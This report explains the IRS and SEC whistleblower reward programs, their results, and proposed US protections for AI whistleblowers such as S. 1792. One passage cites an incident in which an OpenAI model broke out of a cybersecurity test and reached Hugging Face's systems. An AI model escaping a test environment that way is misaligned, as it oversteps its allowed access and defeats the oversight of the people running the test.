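# The IRS and SEC whistleblower reward programs as precedents for paying AI whistleblowers

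## How do the IRS and SEC reward programs work?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, both pay whistleblowers a share of the money that their information helps the agency collect. The share is 15 to 30 percent in large IRS cases and 10 to 30 percent in successful SEC cases. Congress set up the IRS program in its present form in 2006 and the SEC program in 2010.

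### Protecting a whistleblower and paying one

A reward program pays people for information, whether or not anyone retaliated against them. The claimant doesn't have to work for the company. A customer or a financial analyst, for example, can file with the SEC. Anti-retaliation protection is a legal ban on firing, demoting or otherwise punishing someone for making a report. A worker whose employer breaks the ban can win reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. These remedies restore, at best, roughly what the worker had before, and include no payment for the information.

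Rewards and protection from retaliation can exist separately. The IRS program ran for more than twelve years before Congress gave tax whistleblowers their own protection from retaliation in 2019. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025, would protect whistleblowers but not pay them.

Both agencies calculate an award as a percentage of collected proceeds, meaning the money the government receives from the violator rather than the sum it demands. Each agency must pay a whistleblower who meets the statutory conditions and can choose only the percentage, within a fixed range.

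The older American model is the qui tam lawsuit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of what the suit recovers. Congress wrote it into the False Claims Act in 1863 to catch suppliers who were cheating the Union army. Amendments in 1943 made such suits much less attractive, and few people brought them until Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, sponsored the Senate bill that revived them in 1986. The 1986 amendments raised damages from double to triple the government's loss and gave a successful whistleblower, in most cases, 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the Justice Department joined the suit and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. A qui tam plaintiff can continue without the government, whereas an IRS or SEC whistleblower gets no award if the agency declines to bring a case, because only the agency can bring one. The False Claims Act also excludes tax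 claims, so a person who knew of a tax fraud in 1986 still depended on the IRS's own, much weaker scheme.

### From informant payments to the Whistleblower Office

That scheme was already more than a century old. The IRS legal memorandum *PMTA 2012-10* (2012) traces it to an 1867 law. The current text and its history are in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 7623*. Until 1996, the Treasury Secretary could pay such sums "as he may deem necessary" for detecting tax offenders and bringing them to trial, up to the amount Congress had appropriated for the purpose. In 1996, Congress extended the payments to the detection of underpayments generally and let the IRS pay them from the money the information brought in. Informants still had no right to payment. The IRS decided whether to pay and how much, with no minimum.

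As chair of the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax legislation, Grassley was largely responsible for Congress changing this. Section 406 of the Tax Relief and Health Care Act, enacted on December 20, 2006, kept the discretionary payments as subsection (a) of section 7623 and added mandatory awards in subsection (b). It created the IRS Whistleblower Office to analyze tips and set the awards. It also let whistleblowers appeal to the United States Tax Court, which is independent of the IRS, and required the Treasury to report to Congress every year on how the section was working.

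### An IRS claim, step by step

A whistleblower applies for an IRS award by filing Form 211, signed under penalty of perjury. The whistleblower doesn't negotiate a contract or need a lawyer. The Whistleblower Office screens the submission, which often becomes several numbered claims, and then investigates the matter itself or assigns it to another part of the IRS, usually the examiners who audit returns. The office may ask the whistleblower for more help. The IRS directs that help, and the whistleblower may not pose as a federal employee while giving it.

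For years, the IRS told whistleblowers little about what happened to their claims because tax returns are confidential. The IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes how this changed in 2019. The IRS must now notify whistleblowers when it refers their claim for examination and when the taxpayer makes a payment that their information helped to bring about.

Collecting the money is the slow part of the process. A taxpayer who agrees with the examiners may pay at once, but one who disagrees can go to the IRS's Independent Office of Appeals, then to court, and then take the full period the law allows for payment. Even after the money arrives, the IRS holds back the award until the taxpayer can no longer claim a refund, which generally takes two years, because the award comes out of the proceeds and the government might have to return them. Awards therefore tend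 to arrive years after the tip. To shorten the wait, the IRS Whistleblower Office now often splits a large claim and pays on the parts that are finished, a practice it calls disaggregation.

An award is mandatory only if the proceeds in dispute exceed $2 million and, when the taxpayer is an individual, that person's gross income exceeds $200,000 in at least one of the tax years at issue. Because the $2 million threshold applies to the amount in dispute, a case can meet it even if the IRS ends up collecting less. If a case falls below either threshold, the whistleblower may still receive a discretionary payment under subsection (a), with no minimum amount.

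Within the 15 to 30 percent range, the office sets the figure by how substantially the whistleblower contributed to the action. Under the U.S. Code it can go below 15 percent in two situations:

- If the case rests mainly on specific allegations already public through a hearing, a government report or audit, or the news media, the award can be anything up to 10 percent. This cap does not apply if the whistleblower was the original source of the information that started the action.
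- If the whistleblower planned and initiated the conduct behind the underpayment, the office may reduce the award by whatever it finds appropriate. If a court convicts the whistleblower of a crime arising from that role, the office has to deny the award altogether.

The section does not reduce awards for people who merely took part in the scheme. A bookkeeper who followed orders can receive the full 30 percent, while the executive who devised the scheme receives a reduced award or nothing.

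The office first sends the whistleblower a preliminary recommendation and later a final letter. The whistleblower then has 30 days to appeal to the Tax Court, and can contest either a denial or the percentage awarded. But in *Li v. Commissioner* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Tax Court has no power to review the IRS's decision to reject a tip at the outset and take no action on it, so a whistleblower cannot use this appeal to force an investigation.

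In 2018 Congress redefined "proceeds" in the IRS whistleblower statute. The earlier wording listed penalties, interest and other additions to tax, which left it unclear whether money collected under other laws counted. The definition now includes criminal fines, civil forfeitures and money from violations of reporting requirements, if they arise under laws the IRS has authority to administer, enforce or investigate. Congress also applied the new definition to earlier tips on which the IRS had not yet made a final award decision.

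The 2019 amendment added the missing protection against retaliation. It covers employees who report a suspected tax violation to a supervisor or to the government. An employee who suffers reprisal can complain to the Secretary of Labor within 180 days, and can go to federal court for a jury trial if the Secretary has not issued a final decision within another 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement, double back pay, all lost benefits with interest, and legal fees. The employee cannot sign these rights away, and an employer cannot force the dispute into arbitration.

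### How the SEC program differs

Congress created the SEC program in section 922 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. The statutory text is in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade § 78u–6*. Like the IRS, the SEC pays whistleblowers a percentage of the money collected, but its minimum is lower, at 10 percent. Its threshold is also lower: the SEC's action must result in monetary sanctions above $1 million, including penalties, interest and disgorgement (the surrender of illegal gains). The SEC program has no test of the violator's income and no discretionary tier for smaller cases. If several people helped, they share a total of 10 to 30 percent.

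The whistleblower has to supply original information, which must come from their own knowledge or analysis and be new to the agency. Analysis of public documents can qualify, but according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), it has to reveal something not apparent from the documents themselves, so just submitting a suspicious annual report is not enough.

IRS whistleblowers use one form to submit a tip and apply for an award. At the SEC, the whistleblower first submits only a tip. If a case follows with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and the whistleblower then has 90 days to apply. Whistleblowers are responsible for watching for the notice themselves. SEC staff issue a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest before the Commission makes a final one.

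A nervous employee would probably notice first that the SEC program, unlike the IRS program, lets whistleblowers file anonymously. A lawyer must submit the tip and keep a signed copy of the form, and the SEC learns the whistleblower's identity only when it is about to pay a reward. IRS claimants must sign the application themselves.

The IRS pays awards out of what it collected in the case, while the SEC pays them from an Investor Protection Fund, which Congress financed with sanctions from securities cases where the money did not go to victims. The fund takes in no new sanctions while its balance is above $300 million, and if it cannot cover an award, the SEC makes up the shortfall from the sanctions in that case. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower*, a guide to the process, awards usually take no money away from harmed investors. The SEC can return all the money it collects in a fraud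 case to the victims and still pay the whistleblower.

An otherwise good SEC claim can fail because of timing. A tip counts as voluntary only if it arrives before the SEC or certain other authorities ask the whistleblower about the same subject. If someone goes to a journalist first, and SEC staff read the article and call them before they submit a tip, they lose the award, however much they help afterwards. Schepis (2025), in *Don't Forget to Tip the Tipster*, objects that the rule punishes people for not knowing a technicality, and notes that the IRS and the False Claims Act both allow rewards for whistleblowers who went to the media first. Her paper is a law student's argument for reform, but the SEC does deny such claims. In a 2023 order, it refused an award to someone it accepted had acted in good faith.

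Companies worried from the start that rewards would lead employees to go to the government instead of their internal compliance departments. In response, the SEC made internal reporting optional and ensured that it wouldn't hurt a claim. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the report as made on the earlier date. If the company investigates and gives its findings to the SEC, the employee gets credit for those as well. Using the internal channel can also raise the award percentage, and interfering with it can lower it. Section 7623, which governs tax whistleblower awards, has no comparable provisions.

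Dodd-Frank's protections against retaliation, however, cover only people who give information to the SEC, because that is how the law defines a whistleblower. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that an employee who had reported only internally could not use them. Such an employee has to rely on the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Reporting internally first does not endanger the reward, but an employee must also report to the SEC to be covered by Dodd-Frank.

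The SEC program has stricter rules for people whose job is to find wrongdoing. The SEC's rule, in the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, excludes information that compliance officers and internal auditors obtain through their work. It also excludes what officers and directors learn from someone else's allegation or through the company's own reporting system. Without these exclusions, a compliance officer could withhold a report from the company and collect a reward for giving it to the government. The exclusions don't apply if the person reasonably believes disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or if the company is obstructing an investigation. They also stop applying 120 days after the person tells the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or a supervisor, at which point the person can go to the SEC and claim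 a reward like anyone else. Material under attorney-client privilege has separate, tighter limits.

The SEC has more discretion than the IRS over the size of an award. It considers the significance of the information, how much the whistleblower helped, and the award's value in deterring violations. It can reduce the percentage if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably or took part in the wrongdoing, even if they did not plan it. A whistleblower can appeal a denial to a federal appeals court, but cannot appeal the amount if it falls within the 10 to 30 percent range.

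### What a $10 million case pays

Suppose an employee tells the IRS that a company has hidden income, and the IRS acts on the tip and collects $10 million. The award would be between $1.5 million and $3 million. If the employee had instead reported securities fraud and the SEC had collected $10 million, the award would be between $1 million and $3 million.

| Result of the tip | IRS award | SEC award |
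|---|---|---|
| $10 million demanded, all collected | $1.5–3 million | $1–3 million |
| $10 million demanded, $4 million collected | $0.6–1.2 million | $0.4–1.2 million |
| $10 million demanded, nothing collected | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1.5 million demanded, all collected | Discretionary, no minimum | $150,000–450,000 |

In a case of this size, the SEC is probably at least as generous as the IRS, despite its lower floor. SEC staff presume the full 30 percent when the award would be $5 million or less and nothing counts against the whistleblower, such as delay or culpability. The presumption can fail if the person gave only limited help, but an ordinary good tip in a $10 million case should bring close to $3 million. The IRS has no such presumption, and it applies sequestration, an automatic cut to many federal payments that was 5.7 percent in fiscal 2024. At that rate, the IRS range falls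 to about $1.41–2.83 million.

The third row matters most for anyone thinking of using the model elsewhere. If the company is bankrupt or has moved its money out of reach, the whistleblower gets nothing, even if the information was accurate and the agency won. The whistleblower also gets nothing for a warning that stops a violation before there is anything to penalize. The SEC accepts tips about violations that are about to occur, but it can pay for them only if sanctions follow.

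### The spread to other agencies

Dodd-Frank also created a reward program at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets. The program has the same 10 to 30 percent range and $1 million threshold. Jaeger (2026), in *CFTC proposes to amend Whistleblower Rule, signals more enforcement activity*, reported in July that the CFTC had proposed revising the program's rules.

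The Justice Department was more cautious in the pilot program it announced in August 2024, which covers corruption, health care fraud and some offenses by financial institutions. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Existing Federal Whistleblower Reward Programs*, the department may pay up to 30 percent of the first $100 million in net forfeited proceeds and up to 5 percent of the next $400 million, for a maximum of $50 million. The program sets no minimum award, and in that respect it is closer to the old IRS informant payments than to the 2006 Act.

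The newest copy is the whistleblower program at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the bureau responsible for rules against money laundering. Congress created the program in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 without a minimum award or dedicated funding, and added both in 2022. FinCEN did not propose detailed rules until March 30, 2026, more than five years after the program's creation, according to Covington & Burling's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026).

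FinCEN's formal notice, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), proposes paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the monetary penalties that the government collects after a successful action by the Treasury or the Justice Department. It covers violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main anti-money-laundering statute, and of the laws behind US economic sanctions. The proposal follows the SEC's program in its percentages and in details such as a 120-day waiting period for certain insiders, which Noste, Param and colleagues (2026) noted for the law firm Holland & Knight.

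Comments on the proposal closed on June 1, 2026. In late October, the proposal was still the only rulemaking on FinCEN's list of *Program Updates*. But the bureau was already soliciting tips, and had just released a bulletin in seven more languages, including Farsi, Arabic and Mandarin, asking for information on Iran-related illicit finance.

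## How well have the reward programs performed?

Between 2007 and July 2026, the IRS recovered more than $8 billion with the help of whistleblowers and paid them over $1.4 billion, according to the IRS (2026). The SEC, which made its first award in 2012, has awarded more than $2.4 billion. But most people who send in a tip get nothing, and those the IRS pays have usually waited about ten years. The programs' deterrent effect is harder to measure, though a few studies have found one.

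### The IRS record

In fiscal 2024, the IRS made 105 awards totaling $123.5 million, or 26 percent of the $474.7 million it had collected in those cases. The average share since 2007 was 17.7 percent. Twenty-one mandatory awards accounted for $120.5 million of the total, averaging $5.7 million. The other 84 awards were discretionary and averaged about $36,000.

The IRS pays few of the claims it receives. Its Whistleblower Office received 5,660 submissions that year and divided them into 14,926 claims, generally one for each taxpayer named. Of the 13,221 claims it closed, it paid 700 and denied 73 percent because they contained nothing the IRS could act on. It also turned away 2,064 claims that it considered legitimate, almost three for every one it paid. The IRS lacked the resources to pursue 1,451 of these, and in the other 613 the legal deadline for assessing the tax had passed or was too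 close.

Collections seem to have continued at a similar pace since then. The running total was $7.5 billion in June 2025, according to the IRS (2025), and had passed $8 billion by July 2026.

A few very large cases dominate these totals. The best-known award went to Bradley Birkenfeld, an American who worked in Geneva for the Swiss bank UBS and helped rich clients hide money from the IRS. In 2007, he began telling US authorities how the business worked. UBS agreed in February 2009 to pay $780 million, admitted helping Americans conceal accounts, and later handed over details of more than 4,000 of the accounts.

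Birkenfeld went to prison after pleading guilty in 2008 to conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors said he had held back information about his biggest client. The IRS still paid him $104 million in September 2012, a few weeks after his release. His conviction did not rule out an award, because UBS was already running the scheme when he joined.

His award made up 83 percent of the $125.4 million that the IRS paid whistleblowers that year. Annual totals also vary widely. In fiscal 2016, the IRS made 418 awards worth $61.4 million, while in fiscal 2018 it made about half as many and paid five times as much, $312.2 million. The three highest years (2012, 2018 and 2024) account for roughly 40 percent of everything the program has paid, so a rise or fall from one year to the next is weak evidence of how well the IRS is running it.

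### Why IRS awards take ten years

IRS whistleblowers who received mandatory awards in fiscal 2024 had waited an average of 10.87 years since filing their claims, and those who received discretionary awards had waited an average of 9.8 years. These figures come from *FY 2024 at the IRS Whistleblower Office*, a summary of IRS data by The Anti-Fraud Coalition, which supports whistleblowers.

The Whistleblower Office's own work took up only 1.09 of those years. The rest went to audits, appeals, collection and the refund period. In March 2020, Congress lengthened some of these waits by letting businesses hurt by the pandemic carry losses back five years, which kept old tax bills open. Waits can also grow when several whistleblowers contribute to the same case, because the IRS can't pay any of them until all have accepted their awards or finished litigating.

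At the end of September 2024, the IRS Whistleblower Office had 31,852 open claims, 5.7 percent more than a year earlier. About 13,000 of them were waiting for the IRS to finish its work on a related taxpayer. The office expects average waits to grow as these claims age.

Grassley has complained for years that the IRS is slow to use whistleblowers' information and to pay for it. He and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, have sponsored several versions of an IRS Whistleblower Program Improvement Act. The bills would have the Tax Court review award decisions afresh and would exempt awards from the sequestration cut. The IRS would also owe interest if it had not sent an award recommendation within a year after the money was collected and the refund period ended.

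The interest provision would probably change little. In fiscal 2024, the IRS sent its recommendations for mandatory awards an average of eight days before it had met both of those conditions. Once it had met every requirement for payment, it took another 48 days to pay. Nearly all the delay comes earlier, while the taxpayer is using rights that Congress is unlikely to cut back to help whistleblowers.

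The IRS has tried to pay sooner by splitting up large claims, and $109.4 million of its fiscal 2024 awards came from claims it had split. The Whistleblower Office also grew from 49 to 84 employees that year, partly by absorbing a team from elsewhere in the agency. Its first multi-year operating plan, released in April 2025, contains 38 initiatives, and its aims include paying awards "fairly and as soon as possible" and making better use of valuable tips (IRS, 2025). The IRS has since put its claim form online, and by July 2026 submissions had reached record rates. The additional claims may only lengthen the queue unless the IRS has enough examiners to follow up the good ones.

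### The SEC record

The SEC received 3,001 tips in 2012 and made its first award that August, for $50,000. The program grew much larger over the next decade, but tips and awards have moved in opposite directions since 2023.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two most prolific filers | Individual awards | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 18,000 | About 11,000 | 68 | $600 million |
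| 2024 | About 24,980 | About 11,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 15,000 | 48 | $60 million |
| 2026 | – | – | 65 | $158 million |

Two people account for much of the apparent growth in SEC tips. They sent about 7,000 in fiscal 2023, 14,000 in 2024 and 12,000 in 2025. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, found no growth between 2023 and 2024 once their tips were excluded, and suggested that the program was leveling off. This now looks premature, since tips from everyone else rose by about a third in 2025.

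Large awards also drive the SEC's totals. One person received a record $279 million in 2023, almost half of that year's total. Of the 2024 total, about $98 million went to two people who shared an award, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The SEC made no award of similar size in 2025, and total awards fell to their lowest level since 2017. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists a joint award of about $12 million among its notable cases. The SEC still paid whistleblowers $170 million in 2025, mostly for awards it had made earlier.

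*SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that three people had received nearly 90 percent of the $88 million awarded so far that fiscal year, and that the median award was under $500,000. The SEC then awarded about $70 million more before the fiscal year ended on September 30. The final figures in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) work out to an average of $2.4 million per award, almost twice the 2025 average but far below the $8.8 million of 2023.

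Critics say the SEC has become stingy with awards. In fiscal 2025, it refused awards to 275 people, more than five times as many as it rewarded. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" would deter the senior executives who know the most. But many of the refusals are unsurprising, because anyone can apply after the SEC posts a notice, including people whose tips never reached the investigators. In Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a lawyer for whistleblowers, saw "reason for cautious optimism."

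In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had delayed reporting, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026) describes a July order that awarded about $3.5 million to someone who had waited at least 27 months to report. For about a year of that time, the person knew about the program and had a lawyer. It also describes a June order granting the full 30 percent to a chief compliance officer, who qualified through the exception for preventing serious harm to investors. The SEC had not yet collected anything in that case, so it could not pay the officer.

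Future awards may be smaller because the SEC is imposing smaller sanctions. In fiscal 2026, it obtained orders for $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026), compared with $8.2 billion two years earlier. More than half of the earlier figure came from one judgment against Terraform Labs, a bankrupt cryptocurrency company, but the drop is steep even without it. A whistleblower's reward depends on how hard the agency pursues violators, which can change between the tip and the award.

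### Do rewards expose or prevent more wrongdoing?

The billions collected don't show that the rewards worked, because some whistleblowers would have come forward without them and the government would have found some of the violations on its own. Birkenfeld complained to UBS's compliance staff in 2005, before Congress created mandatory awards, so the awards can't explain why he first objected, though they may have influenced his later decision to go to the US government.

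The best-known evidence that rewards matter comes from qui tam lawsuits. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who had exposed each one. Of the cases revealed by employees or outsiders, employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The employees' share was 41 percent in health care, where whistleblowers can bring qui tam suits because the government pays many of the bills, and 14 percent in industries without that option.

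This gap is large, but health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. Hospital billing, for example, leaves records that many employees can see. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, avoids part of this problem by comparing whistleblowers under the same law, the False Claims Act, which federal courts applied in different ways. Where whistleblowers stood to gain more, they filed more suits, and the government joined and settled a larger share of them. If bigger rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

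Neither study measures deterrence, the violations that people decide not to commit because a colleague might report them. Recovery figures can be misleading here, because a program that stopped all fraud would collect nothing. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tried to measure deterrence in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Some companies already faced a risk from paid whistleblowers before 2010, because state pension funds owned their shares and state versions of the False Claims Act covered fraud against those funds. Dodd-Frank changed less for these companies, so Berger and Lee used them as a comparison group. After the law passed, the likelihood of accounting fraud at the other companies fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to that group.

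Jacob Raleigh's *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* reached a similar conclusion. But researchers can only observe fraud that someone detects or that leaves traces in the accounts, so some of the apparent decline could be better concealment. Dodd-Frank also introduced rewards, anonymous filing and new protection against retaliation at once, so it's hard to tell from a before-and-after study of the law how much of the effect came from the money.

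The UBS case also had effects outside the bank. Between 2009 and 2018, about 56,000 taxpayers came forward under IRS programs that offered reduced penalties for declaring offshore accounts, and they paid $11.1 billion. That is more than the IRS attributes to all its whistleblowers since 2007. Birkenfeld's disclosures were one of several causes, which also included prosecutions of other banks and new reporting laws. His award didn't include a share of this money.

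### Law firms and mass-produced tips

Some critics accept that rewards bring in information but object to the industry around them. The legal scholar Alexander Platt argued in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) that the SEC has in effect handed part of its work to private lawyers, because it receives more tips than its staff can examine closely and relies on experienced law firms to pick out the promising ones. These firms, some of them run by former SEC officials, influence what the SEC investigates without having the public duties of a government agency.

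*AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, a 2024 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, builds on Platt's work and compares the program to tax farming, the ancient Roman practice of leaving tax collection to private contractors. One law practice, led by a former SEC assistant director, had won about 20 percent of all SEC awards through 2022. Schneier and Sanders worry that such firms could investigate a client's competitors for a fee, or take money from a company to stop investigating it. They give no example of a firm doing either, but they note that ransomware groups have threatened to report their victims to the SEC.

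A lawyer who works for a share of the award earns nothing from a bad tip, so they have good reason to turn it away. This saves the SEC time, but it also favors cases with large, collectible penalties. A whistleblower with an important but unprofitable case may struggle to find a lawyer.

Schneier and Sanders also say that the flood of tips has not led to more enforcement actions. But the number of actions depends heavily on how many staff the SEC has, and better tips could lead to stronger cases without increasing their number. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) studied financial misreporting and found that cases involving whistleblowers ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences, although whistleblowers may have been more likely to report the worst frauds.

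Their warning about AI is more convincing. AI tools can search public filings for possible violations and write up the results, which makes it easy to submit tips in bulk. A company could use them to flood the SEC with complaints about its rivals, or with minor complaints about itself that distract from a worse violation. The two people who sent 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024 have already shown how much work a few filers can create. The SEC can ban people from the program, and banned five in fiscal 2025, but only if they have made at least three frivolous award claims. It can't use this power against someone who sends thousands of useless tips and never applies for an award.

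The IRS has a similar problem. Some people have submitted hundreds of claims based only on public information, and the Whistleblower Office still tries to process and answer every one. AI could also help both agencies sort their tips and help employees without lawyers write clearer ones. Whether or not it does, a reward program needs a budget for reviewing tips.

### Britain's change of course

In July 2014, the UK's financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, advised against copying the American programs after looking at them. They told Parliament they had found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. In their view, the US system benefited only a few people and generated large legal fees. They also feared that rewards would undermine companies' internal reporting and encourage malicious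 reports or entrapment.

Some of these points still hold. The SEC pays only a few dozen people a year, and lawyers take a substantial part of the money. But the SEC program was only three years old in 2014, and most research on its effects came later. A 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, found that rewards increase the volume of whistleblowing, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

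HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, took a different view from the financial regulators. It had long made small discretionary payments to informants, and in November 2025 it introduced a scheme that can pay them 15 to 30 percent of the tax it collects, the same percentages as the IRS. The information must bring in at least £1.5 million, and HMRC does not guarantee payment. The IRS says it has been assisting the British program. If British tax cases take as long as American ones, the first large awards could be years away.

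## What do US laws and bills offer people who report AI risks?

No US law pays people simply for reporting that an AI system is dangerous. California law protects some AI workers who report catastrophic risks, and Grassley's bill would protect many more, but neither offers a reward. The SEC can already pay a whistleblower who shows that an AI company misled its investors. A bill the Senate passed in May 2026 would let the Commerce Department pay people who report AI chip smuggling.

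### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo to promise never to disparage it when he resigned as a researcher in 2024. He refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million in equity that he had already earned, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). The news site Vox published the terms that May. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

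In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They said ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared didn't involve breaking the law. They wanted protection for reports of serious risks to the public, even when no law has been broken. Such reports can be called danger disclosures.

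Whistleblowers then filed a complaint with the SEC in July, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the agreements that summer, and his office cites the letter as background to his bill.

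### What Grassley's bill would do

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on May 15, 2025, with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It isn't limited to people who work for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. For example, a nurse who reported a hospital's faulty diagnostic AI could qualify.

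The bill protects reports about two things:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Leaving a leading model's files on a poorly protected server would be an example.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

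The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the report describes one of these. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the danger clause with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Grassley's bill would not have required the employee to identify a law that OpenAI was breaking.

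The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees who blow the whistle. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. But courts do consider how likely the harm is and how soon it might happen, as the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). An engineer who has watched a model defeat its safeguards should therefore have a good case, while one who fears what the company's models might do in three years could have trouble, even if many experts share that fear.

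The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress, and internal reports to a supervisor or anyone with authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't mention journalists or the public. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, but the bill would not clearly have protected him if he had.

Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary doesn't issue a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, or three from when the worker learned the relevant facts. But it borrows its Labor Department procedure from an aviation whistleblower law that gives employees only 90 days to complain, so a worker who waits longer might never get to court.

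The borrowed procedure makes the worker's case easier to prove. The worker has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case under the same rules, the Supreme Court held that an employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

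This could matter in cases like one Sayidali and colleagues describe. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her concerns, and she denies the misconduct it alleged. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but under the bill, OpenAI would bear much of the burden of proof once she had shown a link between her objection and the firing.

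A worker who wins would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Workers couldn't sign these rights away, and employers couldn't force disputes into arbitration.

Many AI workers, though, receive much of their pay as equity in a private company, which they can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. The bill bans discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment," which a court might read as covering a company that cancels a former employee's shares. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to say so explicitly. They also want protection for unpaid outside researchers who test AI models. The bill covers only people the company pays, while the SEC program has long been open to outsiders.

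### Why the bill has no reward

S. 1792 would not pay whistleblowers an award. Grassley has argued that AI workers feel unable to speak up and that Congress needs their information to keep pace with the industry, but neither he nor his cosponsors appear to have explained publicly why the bill leaves out awards. Grassley has supported rewards elsewhere, and was behind both the 1986 revival of qui tam suits and the 2006 IRS program. The 22 groups that endorsed the bill in a letter to the Senate labor committee include the National Whistleblower Center and The Anti-Fraud Coalition, which both support reward programs.

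One possible reason S. 1792 includes no award is that it would give the government nothing to collect. The IRS and the SEC pay awards for information that helps them collect money. S. 1792 does not require AI companies to test their models or keep them secure, and it sets no fine for failing to do so. Employers would owe money under it only to workers who have suffered retaliation. To add a 10 to 30 percent award, Congress would first have to create a penalty or find another source of money.

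### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

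The amendment's fate was still unclear in early December. The House had passed its defense bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared that bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed one. If so, the amendment's survival would depend on the leaders negotiating the final text. On December 4, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that these leaders had agreed to add three bills on chip exports and could release the package within days. The report doesn't mention whistleblower protections, but it covers only the chip measures.

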